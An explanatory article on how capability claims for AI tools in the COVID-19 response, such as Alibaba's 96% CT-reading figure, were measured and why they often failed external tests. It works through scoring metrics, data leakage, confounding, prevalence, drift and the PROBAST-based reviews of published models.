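# AI in the COVID-19 response and the testing of capability claims in emergencies

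## What was claimed for AI in 2020 and how such claims are measured

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers, companies and governments turned to artificial intelligence (AI) to help respond to the disease, which was first identified in December 2019. Most of their systems used machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from example data instead of following rules written by a person. Developers said these systems could detect the infection from a scan or a cough, identify patients likely to die, forecast the course of the epidemic and find drugs to treat the disease. These were capability claims, which are statements that an AI system can do a specific task at a specific level of performance under specific conditions. Claims made in 2020 usually gave the level of performance as a percentage but often omitted the conditions.

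### The first half of 2020

By 30 April 2020 the world had more than 3.2 million confirmed cases and over 220,000 deaths, according to *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020). Hospitals needed to know quickly who had the virus, since one infected patient in the wrong ward could infect the others there. The standard test was PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies the virus's genetic material from a swab until a machine can detect it. Researchers used PCR as the reference test, which means they treated its results as correct when they evaluated other methods, although it missed some infections. The review *Role of Chest Computed Tomography* describes a group of 51 patients who were all eventually found to have COVID-19. The first swab detected the virus in 36 of them, and most of the others needed a second.

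PCR tests were also scarce. Japan was still struggling to expand its testing capacity in the middle of the year, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's AI helps detect coronavirus pneumonia within a minute*. But Japan had many CT scanners, which assemble X-ray images into cross-sections of the body. The Tokyo medical information company M3 (2020) cited a figure of about 111 scanners per million people when it launched its own scan-reading product. A CT scan produces images immediately, and many patients with COVID-19 have hazy patches in the lungs that a doctor can see on the scan. This made a program that could read those patches attractive.

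The data for building AI tools came mostly from China, where the disease had appeared months earlier than anywhere else. Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, recalled the mood of March 2020 in MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid*: "If there's any time that AI could prove its usefulness, it's now."

A life-science journal takes about six months to accept a manuscript, because other scientists must first examine it in peer review. Many COVID-19 researchers therefore posted preprints, which anyone can read before that review. Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021), in *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, counted more than 19,000 publications on COVID-19 by the end of April 2020, about 35% of them preprints. *Outbreaks of publications about emerging infectious diseases* found that preprints were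 the majority in January and February. Readers got results months earlier but had to judge the methods for themselves.

### Four kinds of claim

Diagnosis drew the most work. Technology companies and hospital research groups built programs to read chest scans, and a team at MIT later offered a classifier for recorded coughs. The Shanghai firm Yitu had a CT reader running in a local hospital by 28 January, according to Sixth Tone's *Scan-Reading AI Systems Are Helping Doctors Diagnose COVID-19*. China's industry ministry appealed for AI products on 4 February, and twelve days later an industry alliance in Shanghai published a list of nearly 300, including cleaning robots and chatbots. Wynants and colleagues found 66 prediction models in papers up to 7 April, of which 47 were for diagnosis, and 34 of those used images.

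Another 16 of the 66 predicted whether patients who already had the disease would die, become severely ill or have a long hospital stay. Hospital researchers made most of these, including a team in Wuhan whose rule for predicting death needed only three blood measurements. Doctors short of beds and staff wanted to know which patients to watch most closely.

Universities and companies forecast the course of the epidemic, and health departments wanted these forecasts to plan for the peak. Early forecasts of deaths in the United States became front-page news. Field's *How Alibaba Is Aiding In Diagnosing COVID-19 Cases And Sharing Information* reports that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, offered a forecasting tool with a stated accuracy of 98%. That figure means little unless one knows how far ahead the tool was forecasting. The Canadian company BlueDot claimed that its software had detected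 the outbreak before the official warnings.

Drug-discovery companies said that AI could search existing medicines for one that would work against COVID-19. No proven treatment existed and a new molecule takes years to develop, so an existing drug was the best hope for a quick treatment. In February 2020, the London company BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

### Alibaba's 96%

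On 15 February 2020 Alibaba announced that its research institute, DAMO Academy, had a system that could interpret a suspected patient's CT scan within 20 seconds and with 96% accuracy. A scan has about 300 images and takes a doctor 5 to 15 minutes to read, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba AI can read CT images in 20 seconds with 96% accuracy* (2020). The team had trained the program on more than 5,000 cases, and the 96% referred to telling COVID-19 pneumonia from ordinary viral pneumonia. The claim was early and widely repeated, and, unusually, outsiders later tested a product built on the company's algorithm.

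Xu Minfeng, an algorithm expert at DAMO, said in *How DAMO Academy’s AI System Detects Coronavirus Cases*, an interview on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, that training began on 4 February and that the first version took a little under five days. By the time of the interview, 26 hospitals were using the system. Sun's *Alibaba Cloud opens its AI coronavirus diagnostic tool for free* reported that in March Alibaba offered the system free to doctors worldwide and said more than 160 Chinese hospitals were using it.

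Neither CnTechPost's report nor Alizila's interview describes the patients behind the 96% figure or cites a paper. Sixth Tone noted at the time that no evidence yet supported it. Gong Xiangyang, a radiologist at Zhejiang Provincial People's Hospital, told the outlet that COVID-19 can look identical to other pneumonias, including influenza, on a scan, and that the figure "sounds like a PR gimmick". Months later, Field still could not establish whether anyone independent had checked it.

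Gong's suspicion may have been too harsh, but readers could not check it. Nobody outside the company knew how many patients the test included, or whether they came from the hospitals that had supplied the training scans. It was also unclear what counted as a case. CnTechPost explained that Chinese guidelines at the time allowed doctors to diagnose COVID-19 from CT images without a PCR result. If Alibaba used such diagnoses as its correct answers, the 96% measured how often the program agreed with radiologists, not how often it found the virus. The figure also did not distinguish between infected patients the program missed and healthy ones it flagged.

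The claim about speed was better, because it at least included a comparison. In Alibaba's own comparison, its system was nearly 60 times faster than a person. But computing time doesn't measure the time saved on a case. Shan Fei, a senior radiologist in Shanghai who used rival systems, told Sixth Tone that AI could halve the time spent on a case, with doctors still making the decision.

### What the scores mean

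An example with ten invented patients shows how the usual scores work. A model estimates each patient's risk of infection as a number between 0 and 1, and a PCR test then determines who had the virus.

| Patient | Model's risk | PCR result | Model's answer at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | infected | flagged |
| B | 0.90 | infected | flagged |
| C | 0.85 | not infected | flagged (wrong) |
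| D | 0.80 | infected | flagged |
| E | 0.70 | not infected | flagged (wrong) |
| F | 0.40 | infected | cleared (wrong) |
| G | 0.30 | not infected | cleared |
| H | 0.20 | not infected | cleared |
| I | 0.10 | not infected | cleared |
| J | 0.05 | not infected | cleared |

Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the test flags. Here four patients had the virus and the model flagged three, so sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people whom the test clears. The model cleared four of six, so specificity is 67%. Both depend on the cut-off. If it is lowered to 0.25, the model also catches patient F, which raises sensitivity to 100%, but it wrongly flags G, which lowers specificity to 50%. A developer can always raise one figure by accepting a drop in the other, so readers can learn almost nothing about a model from either figure alone.

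Accuracy, the score in Alibaba's announcement, is the share of all answers that are right. It is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many infected and uninfected people are in the group, so it can hide a large difference between the two. Doctors in Wuhan compared chest CT with PCR in 1,014 patients, and the review *The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* gives the accuracy of the scans as 68%. Their sensitivity was 97% and their specificity was 25%, which means they picked up nearly every infected patient but cleared only a quarter of uninfected patients.

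Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them. In March 2020 Alibaba Cloud's product page listed an accuracy of 0.96, a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.98. No single two-way test can produce those three numbers. The 0.96 may have come from the harder task of sorting scans into COVID-19, common pneumonia and everything else, or from a different set of patients. The product page did not describe the test data, so there is no way to find out.

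The AUC (area under the curve, sometimes called the C index) needs no cut-off. It is the proportion of pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient in which the infected patient has the higher predicted risk. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B each outrank all six uninfected patients, D outranks five and F outranks four, so the AUC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

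A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Dividing every risk in the table by ten would leave the AUC at 0.875, but patient A, who is infected, would then have a predicted risk below 10%. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. The five highest risks in the table average 0.84, but only three of those five patients had the virus, a rate of 0.60, so the model overstates high risks. The five lowest average 0.21, close to the actual rate of 0.20. With real data, researchers draw a smooth curve across the whole range of predicted risks, and Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) complain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that many never publish one. The omission matters most where a doctor acts on the predicted risk, for instance by sending home everyone under 5%.

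### Where the test patients come from

How strong a score is as evidence depends on whose data produced it. A score is least informative when the model is tested on the same patients it learned from. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using records from a large trial of injured patients. A model predicting death had a true AUC of about 0.815 on these records. When they built the model on small samples and scored it on those same samples, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

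Internal validation tests the model on held-out data from the source it was built on, typically a random portion. Collins and colleagues object to calling that portion independent, as some authors do, because the data still come from the same hospitals, scanners and record-keeping practices. External validation uses data from a different source, such as another hospital or country, and scores commonly fall. *A deep learning algorithm using CT images* reports that a model for reading COVID-19 scans had an AUC of 0.93 in internal validation and 0.81 in external validation, with specificity falling from 87% to 67%.

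In a prospective test, researchers fix the predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, so nobody can adjust the model or exclude patients to make the predictions fit. Collecting new data also tends to produce better records than reusing old ones, but Riley and colleagues warn that it takes time and money, and in the spring of 2020 time was scarcer than money. A prospective test at the hospital that built the model gives little evidence of how the model would perform at other hospitals, so the most convincing tests are both prospective and external. Even those tests measure only whether the predictions are right. Finding out whether patients do better when doctors have the predictions requires a randomised trial.

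M3 turned Alibaba's algorithm into a product called Ali-M3, trained on 7,038 cases, for which DAMO reported a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 99.2%. Ikenoue, Kataoka and colleagues (2021) tested it externally in *Accuracy of deep learning-based computed tomography diagnostic system for COVID-19*, using scans of 617 consecutive patients with symptoms at 11 Japanese hospitals between January and mid-April 2020. PCR was the reference, and the people who fed in the scans did not know the PCR results. Ali-M3 correctly classified 233 of the 289 infected patients and 224 of the 328 others. These counts give a sensitivity of 80.6%, a specificity of 68.3% and an accuracy of 74%. The AUC was 0.797.

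The product performed far below the developer's figures, and Ikenoue and colleagues attribute this first to the design of the original study, which compared known COVID-19 cases with known non-cases. In a hospital, the product is used on people who might have the disease, before anyone knows which of them do. The researchers add that about a third of the developer's "positive" patients had a negative PCR and were counted as cases because of their scans. Part of the gap also comes from infections that PCR missed. When the researchers allowed for these, specificity rose to 81% and the AUC to 0.865. This correction is fair, but it still leaves the product well short of 99%.

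The Japanese test was external but used existing records, so it was not prospective. Hardly any of the 617 patients had another viral pneumonia, so the study could not examine whether the software could tell COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias, as Alibaba had advertised in February and Gong had doubted. Ikenoue and colleagues declared that M3 had supplied the software free and that the results supported its approval in Japan. That approval came in June 2020 and covered the program only as an aid to diagnosis. They recommend a lower cut-off of 0.2 for ruling the disease out. At that setting Ali-M3 missed about one infected patient in nine, which seems a lot for a tool meant to keep the virus off a ward.

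### What a complete claim states

For others to be able to check a capability claim, it has to state four things: the task, the population, the comparison and how the test was done. The task must be precise, since "detecting COVID-19" might mean finding the virus or agreeing with a radiologist, in people on their first day of symptoms or in people already on oxygen. The population matters because performance can vary between groups. Ali-M3's AUC, for example, was 0.797 in patients with symptoms but 0.623 in those without. *When the whole is greater than the sum of its parts* sets similar requirements for any clinical prediction model, including when doctors should apply it, to whom and for what purpose. The comparison can be with doctors, an existing test or a simple rule. The description of the test should include how many patients there were, where they came from, what reference was used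 and whether the predictions came before the outcomes.

Alibaba's announcement of February 2020 named a task but gave few other details. The Japanese study, a retrospective external test, supports a much fuller claim. Among 617 patients with symptoms at 11 hospitals in early 2020, Ali-M3 flagged 81% of those with a positive PCR and cleared 68% of those without one. The study did not score radiologists on the same scans, so it does not show whether the program would have sorted those patients any better than the hospitals' own staff.

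## How a model can score well in a study and fail in use

Ali-M3 performed far worse in Japanese hospitals than in its developer's study. Researchers can honestly report a correct score and still be badly wrong about how the model will perform on another hospital's patients, mostly for reasons that simple arithmetic can explain.

### Source confounding

Suppose researchers collect 500 scans of COVID-19 patients, all from hospital A, and 500 scans of other patients, all from hospital B. Only the scanner at A prints a letter in the corner of each image. A model that responds only to the letter ranks every infected patient above every uninfected one, so its AUC is 1.0. Testing it on held-out scans from the same two hospitals won't reveal the problem, because the letter still separates the two groups. At hospital C no scan has the letter, so every patient gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5.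 The hospital is a confounder, a factor linked to both the image and the diagnosis. The letter is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the study data but not elsewhere.

A model can score well by using where an image came from, even if the source only partly predicts the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A rule that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one other image, in which the pneumonia image ranks higher, with ties counted as half. About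 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH, so the rule ranks roughly 73% of pairs correctly. Another 25% are ties because both images come from the same hospital, which brings the total to about 0.86.

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals together, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Much of the combined score therefore came from telling the hospitals apart, which a second network could do for more than 99.9% of the images. At Indiana University's hospitals, which had supplied no training images for the pneumonia model, the AUC was 0.815, a rough figure because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. But Zech and colleagues also built artificial samples that differed only in the pneumonia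 rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH. A tenfold difference between the two rates raised the model's score on images from those hospitals but not on Indiana's.

Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, point out that when cases come from one collection and controls from another, the collection and the diagnosis coincide completely, so the effect of the disease can't be separated from the effect of the source. Some modellers took their controls from a children's hospital in Guangzhou, where patients were no older than five. In a widely reused collection of COVID-19 X-rays, the youngest patient was 20 and the average age was 54. A model trained on both sets can score well by telling adults from children. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine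 learning to detect and prognosticate*, found that 16 of the 61 papers they examined in detail used the children's X-rays, commonly without mentioning their age.

Data from a single hospital are safer but can still mislead. Radiographers prefer to take chest X-rays from behind a standing patient, but they take them from the front when the patient is too ill to leave the bed. In two Spanish datasets, signs of COVID-19 were more common in the bedside images, so a model could learn to recognize the direction of the X-ray instead of the disease. Cough recordings have a similar weakness if most of the infected volunteers have symptoms and most of the others do not.

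Cropping out the labels doesn't solve the problem either. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to identify which of four large X-ray collections an image came from, using 100,000 images from each. The best network was right about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even when the researchers had blacked out everything except the lungs, the heart and nearby vessels. Some of this accuracy may reflect real differences between patients, since one collection was Spanish and three were American, but a diagnostic model can use those differences just as easily.

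### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model while researchers build or test it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) sort leakage into eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on the data it learned from |
| Shared pre-processing | They balance or fill in the data before splitting it, so traces of the test cases enter training |
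| Shared choice of inputs | They pick the most predictive inputs by looking at all cases, including the test cases |
| Duplicates | The same case is in both the training set and the test set |
| Illegitimate inputs | An input gives the answer away, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| Temporal leakage | The model learns from data later than the events it has to predict |
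| Dependent samples | Several images of one patient fall on both sides of the split |
| Sampling bias | The test set does not represent the people the claim is about, for instance because it omits borderline cases |

Kapoor and Narayanan also count an unrepresentative test set as leakage, and they include the hospital effect that Zech and colleagues found. This is a broad use of the term, since a test set can be unrepresentative without giving the model any information it shouldn't have. Temporal leakage can be subtle in epidemic forecasting, where a backtest may use corrected case counts that officials had not yet published on the forecast date.

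By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers by May 2024. These counts include only failures that somebody looked for and reported, so they give the minimum number of affected papers, not the rate. In studies that predicted civil wars, leakage had made complex models seem far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

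Duplicates were a particular danger with COVID-19 because so many datasets were made up of parts copied from others. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein" datasets. The compilers of one combined several collections without realising that one collection already contained another. One paper claimed external validation on a dataset that included both of the datasets used to train its model.

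The team that compiled COVIDx, a popular set of chest X-rays, tried to avoid duplicates by removing images that came from the same web address. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues still found two entries that were probably for the same patient. The entries had different identifiers, but each described a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1°C and gave his symptoms in nearly the same words.

A model's score can be inflated if some test images are also in the training set. Suppose a model is right about 75% of new images, and 40% of the test images are also in the training set. If the model has memorised those, its measured accuracy is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 75% = 85%.

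Altaf, Islam and Akhtar (2021), in *Resetting the baseline*, found an even larger gap when they repeated a published study of 746 CT images. They used the same 14 networks and settings, and changed only how they divided the images. The original study had picked the test images at random. Altaf and colleagues sorted the files by name and held out one fifth at a time. The best accuracy fell from 96.2% to 75.9%, and each of the 14 networks lost between 14 and 26 percentage points.

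If the images had been independent, dividing them at random or by file name should have given about the same result. A gap this large suggests that files with neighbouring names were often near-copies, such as slices from one patient's scan. Random division spreads near-copies across the training and test sets, while division by name mostly keeps them together.

### Small test sets

*Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a model at a hospital in Wuhan on past CT scans of 11 patients with COVID-19 and 31 without. The model detected all 11 cases, a sensitivity of 100%.

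If the program detects only 90% of infected patients, the chance that it finds 11 out of 11 is 0.9 to the 11th power, or 31%. At a true sensitivity of 80%, the chance is still 9%. It drops to 2.5%, the conventional cutoff for each end of a 95% confidence interval, at a sensitivity of about 72%, so the interval runs from about 72% to 100%. A program that misses more than a quarter of infected patients could have produced this result. A perfect score on 100 infected patients would have raised the lower limit to 96%.

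The paper also reports an accuracy of 98.85% per image on about 10,000 images, but these came from the same 42 patients. Slices of one pair of lungs resemble each other, so they don't count as separate tests. The uninfected patients were also easy to classify, because 20 of the 31 had no obvious abnormality on their scans.

Chen and colleagues went further than many by testing their program at a second hospital. It detected 49 of 50 infected patients there, which is decent evidence of sensitivity and puts the true figure between about 89% and almost 100%. But the 50 people in the comparison group were normal controls, so the test shows little about whether the program could tell COVID-19 from another pneumonia.

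### The best of many models

Research teams usually try many networks, settings and combinations of inputs, and report the one that did best. This inflates the score even when no test case leaks into training.

A model that guesses at random on 50 patients, half of them infected, will get 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5. If 100 such models guess independently, the best result tends to lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at roughly 34 right answers, or 68%. A single guessing model would do so well less than 1% of the time, so anyone who sees only the best result and doesn't know about the other 99 will take it for a real discovery. With 500 patients, the best score would be about 56%. If the best model from either test were tried on new patients, its score would fall back to 50% on average.

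Real candidates are usually variations on one design and make many of the same mistakes, so 100 of them give fewer than 100 independent chances of a high score by luck, and the inflation is smaller than in this example. But it is added to whatever real ability the models have, and readers can't correct for it without knowing how many models the team tried. Papers often left this number out. The deep-learning papers that Roberts and colleagues rejected at screening most often lacked a proper account of how the final model was chosen.

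A team can protect itself by choosing the model on one set of data and using the test set only once. It should also fix the cut-off in advance, because picking the cut-off that looks best on the test patients is the same mistake on a smaller scale. But if hundreds of teams compete for the top score on one public dataset, some will win partly by luck. Roberts and colleagues warn that this can happen even when every team has been careful.

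### Prevalence

The next problem can affect a model even if its study had no flaws. A doctor who gets a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to be infected. That likelihood depends not only on the test's sensitivity and specificity but also on prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease. The table applies a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity to two groups of 1,000 people.

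| | Half infected | 2% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 500 | 20 |
| Infected and flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Uninfected people | 500 | 980 |
| Uninfected but flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Positive results that are right | 475 of 500 (95%) | 19 of 68 (28%) |

The test is just as accurate in the second group, but that group has far more uninfected people who could wrongly test positive. Negative results are still very reliable at 2% prevalence, with 931 of 932 correct, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 98% of the people were uninfected to begin with.

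Wynants and colleagues found only five early diagnostic studies that reported prevalence and had recruited patients in a way that made the figure meaningful. Prevalence in those studies ranged from 17% to 79%. Across that range, between 80% and 99% of positive results from the test in the table would be right. Most of the other diagnostic studies collected cases and controls separately or did not explain how they collected them, so the researchers had partly chosen the mix of patients. In the Wuhan test of 42 patients, for example, 84.6% of the positive results were right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would fall to about 24% in a population where 2% have the disease.

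Even this calculation overstates the model's performance, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant. People in a low-prevalence group often have mild disease or no symptoms, and Ali-M3 was much worse at ranking patients without symptoms.

### Labels taken from the scan

When researchers take the correct answers from the scan itself, as Alibaba may have done, the score measures agreement with radiologists.

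In a group of 100 infected patients, 70 might have visible changes in the lungs. A radiologist would label those 70 as positive and the other 30 as negative. A model that flags the same 70 would have a sensitivity of 100% against the radiologist's labels but 70% against actual infection. A study that uses the radiologist's labels would not count the 30 missed infections as errors.

Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 27 consecutive patients who had a CT scan on 5 February 2020. An expert radiologist diagnosed viral pneumonia in 16 of them, and the program flagged all 16. The paper reports this as 100% sensitivity, using the expert reading as the "gold standard". PCR confirmed COVID-19 in eight of the 16, but the researchers had difficulty tracing PCR results for the other eight, who were outpatients. Nobody knows how many of those eight had the virus, or whether any of the 11 patients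 with a negative reading did. The result is good evidence that the program could match an expert, which was useful in a province with fewer than 4,500 radiologists, but much weaker evidence that it could detect infections.

Official case counts had the same weakness when doctors in Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, could diagnose COVID-19 from scans. Chen and colleagues report that 13,332 of the 14,840 new cases announced on 13 February were clinical diagnoses of this kind. A model trained on such cases and tested on others like them would score higher by repeating the radiologists' mistakes.

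Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues argue that the right label depends on the model's purpose. If the aim is to save radiologists time, the label should come from an independent expert who sees only the image, but if the aim is to find infections, it should come from some other test. PCR is the obvious choice, but a model scored against PCR can never appear better than PCR, because whenever the model correctly detects an infection that the swab missed, that detection counts as a false alarm.

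### Change over time

A model can also become inaccurate after publication because the disease, the patients or the treatment changes. This is called drift. For the early COVID-19 models for which Wynants and colleagues could find dates, the data ended by 15 March 2020, so none of the patients had received a COVID-19 vaccine.

Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of death, and better treatment then halves the risk for everyone. Now 10% die, and the model's predictions are twice the real risk. The AUC stays the same, so a hospital that monitors only the AUC will miss the problem. If its doctors send home everyone with a predicted risk under 5%, they will now keep patients with a real risk as low as 2.5%.

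The hospital can fix that by rescaling the predictions. Vaccination is harder to correct for because it protects some patients and not others. A vaccinated 80-year-old may be at lower risk than an unvaccinated 65-year-old, but a model that uses age and has no record of vaccination will rank the 80-year-old as higher risk. A new variant can also change the input. If it damages the lungs less often, a program that reads lung scans will miss more infections because fewer infected patients will have visible damage.

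Early studies offer evidence that moving a model to another hospital can have similar effects. Across six studies of mortality models, the share of patients who died ranged from 8% to 59%, partly because several studies excluded patients who were still in hospital. One model ranked patients at a second Chinese centre almost perfectly, with a C index of 0.98, but its probabilities were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Wynants and colleagues expected most existing models to need adjustment before other health systems could use them. Adjustment requires local outcome data, which take weeks to collect, and in a fast-moving epidemic the model may soon need adjusting again.

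### What the emergency made worse

Several of these faults are common in medical machine learning. Zech and colleagues measured source confounding two years before the pandemic. Researchers in other fields also often divide scans by slice instead of by patient. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) describes an experiment on brain scans in which this error inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%.

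Researchers also continued to test models on patients used in training after the emergency ended. Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, examined a program for outlining diseased areas on chest CT, with data from 89 patients. The scans were originally divided by slice, so every patient in the test set was also in the training set. The program's overlap with the correct outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.67. The overlap fell to 0.21 when Ivchenko put all of each patient's slices in the same set. The corrected test set had only ten patients, so the second figure is imprecise, but another type of network showed nearly the same drop.

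Urgency affected the data most. COVID-19 was new, so no archive held cases and controls collected in the same way, and researchers who wanted a result in weeks took cases from new collections and controls from old ones. A hospital that scanned everyone with suspected COVID-19 for a few months would have had both groups from the same machines, and enough patients for a meaningful test. Because PCR tests were scarce, doctors relied more on scans for diagnosis, and so researchers relied more on scans for labels. Roberts and colleagues directly blame the urgency for the use of datasets with obvious biases, including the scans of children. Haste also encouraged researchers to copy and merge public datasets, and it led many teams to use the same few images, which made it more likely that some model would score well by chance. Drift was faster than usual because the virus and the treatments were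 changing quickly. The prevalence arithmetic is the same in any year, though prevalence rose and fell with each wave.

It is less clear that skipping peer review did much harm. Of the 51 early studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed, 45 were available only as preprints, and review might have improved their reporting. But the CT study that Altaf and colleagues corrected had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Kapoor and Narayanan found that nobody could have spotted the errors in the civil-war studies by reading the papers, so reviewers would have needed the data and the code.

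Some quickly developed models held up much better. *Assisting scalable diagnosis automatically via CT images in the combat against COVID-19* reports that a CT model called COVIDNet had an accuracy of 94.3% in its developers' test. By 23 March 2020, six hospitals had used it nearly 12,000 times, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 88.5% against PCR. These are the developers' own figures, but the drop is modest. They built the model with data from 920 COVID-19 patients and 1,073 patients with other kinds of pneumonia, whereas the training set in Wuhan had 40 COVID-19 patients and 24 controls with no obvious abnormality on their scans.

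## Reviews of the published diagnostic and prognostic models

Any of these faults can ruin a study. Two groups of researchers systematically reviewed the COVID-19 modelling papers to find out how common the faults were. Wynants and colleagues published a "living" review in the medical journal BMJ and updated it as papers appeared. Roberts and colleagues concentrated on chest X-rays and CT scans. Both teams rated the papers with the same checklist, so their results depend heavily on how it works.

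### The PROBAST checklist

Methodologists published the checklist, PROBAST (prediction model risk of bias assessment tool), in 2019. Reviewers use its 20 questions, grouped into four domains, to judge a study's risk of bias, which is the danger that flaws in the design or analysis make the reported accuracy unreliable. The examples in the table come from early studies that Wynants and colleagues reviewed.

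| Domain | What reviewers ask | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Do the patients resemble the people the model is for? | A screening model used controls who had viral pneumonia |
| Predictors | Did researchers measure the inputs in the same way for everyone, and would a doctor have them when using the model? | A model predicting death used each patient's last available blood results |
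| Outcome | Did researchers determine the outcome in the same way for everyone, without relying on the inputs? | Fever was both an input and part of the definition of the disease |
| Analysis | Were there enough patients, and did researchers handle missing data and measure performance properly? | A model predicting long hospital stays learned from 26 patients |

Two reviewers answer the questions separately and then settle their differences. According to Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, a domain is at low risk if every answer is "yes" or "probably yes", and at unclear risk if the paper leaves out information the reviewers need. If any answer is "no", the reviewers use their judgement. A study is at high risk overall if any domain is, and at low risk only if all four are. *A systematic review of clinical health conditions predicted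 by machine learning* states that a new model without external validation counts as high risk even if all four domains are low, unless its developers had an exceptionally large sample and did some internal validation.

This standard is strict, and the overall rating does not show how serious a study's problems are. A careful study with too few patients gets the same rating as one with serious errors in every domain.

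### The living review

The first version of the living review covered 31 models from searches up to 24 March 2020. An update two weeks later brought the total to 66. The table gives the ratings in that update and two later ones.

| End of search | Entries rated | High risk | Unclear risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2020 | 66 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 July 2020 | 232 | 226 | 6 | 0 |
| 17 February 2021 | 606 | 545 | 32 | 29 |

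Of the 606 entries in the final version, published in 2022, 381 were new models and 225 were later tests of existing models, so the same model can appear more than once. Many of the models were far simpler than the word "AI" suggests, and some were scores that a doctor could add up by hand.

The final version lists 731 entries, including 125 diagnostic models. Wynants and colleagues did not rate the diagnostic models again because tests for the virus had become widely available after the summer of 2020. The shortage of tests had made scan-reading programs attractive, and it eased before the review had found any study of such a program with a low risk of bias. The last ratings of diagnostic models come from the July 2020 search, which found 118, including 75 based on medical images. Wynants and colleagues judged that 55 of those 75 came from studies that selected patients in an unsuitable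 or unclear way, and only one of the 75 had a calibration plot.

Two models in the July version were clearly better than the rest. One diagnosed COVID-19, and the other, the 4C Mortality Score, predicted death in hospital. Their developers used data from more than 11,000 and 35,000 patients respectively, and each model missed a rating of low risk of bias only because details on one question were unclear. Their C indexes were 0.84 and 0.77. Much weaker studies reported 0.99, so a nearly perfect score in this literature was, if anything, a reason for suspicion.

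Most of the problems reported in the final version were statistical. Reviewers rated 87% of entries at high risk of bias for analysis, compared with 18% for participants, 17% for outcome and 4% for predictors. The most common fault was too few patients, which affected 408 entries (67%). Half of the new models were developed on data from 414 patients or fewer, and the median number of patients who had the outcome was 74. In 338 entries (56%), researchers had measured performance incompletely or with unsuitable statistics, and only about a quarter of entries had a calibration plot. Developers had nevertheless released about four in ten new models as web calculators, charts or other tools that doctors could use immediately.

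A quarter of the entries were at low risk of bias in every domain except analysis. Wynants and colleagues say that better statistical work could have avoided the problems in these entries. That seems a little generous where the problem was too few patients, since careful analysis can show how uncertain a small study is but can't add patients to it.

### The low-risk studies

The 29 low-risk entries came from only five studies. Four of these produced seven new models in total. The fifth supplied the other 22 entries by testing existing models on the same 411 patients at a single UK centre.

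Low-risk studies of new models reported C indexes between 0.77 and 0.93, while low-risk external validations reported 0.56 to 0.78. The tables in the final version, by Wynants and colleagues, show that the higher scores also came from external validation, which the developers of all seven models had done themselves. The tables therefore don't support reading the difference as a large drop between a developer's test and an independent one.

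The two ranges also cover mostly different models and different people. The four highest scores, from 0.85 to 0.93, belong to the QCovid models, which estimate the risk of hospital admission or death from COVID-19 for people registered with a family doctor in the UK. Ranking people by risk is easier in the general population, which includes healthy 20-year-olds and frail 90-year-olds, than among patients who are all ill enough to be in hospital. The three new models for hospital patients scored between 0.77 and 0.80.

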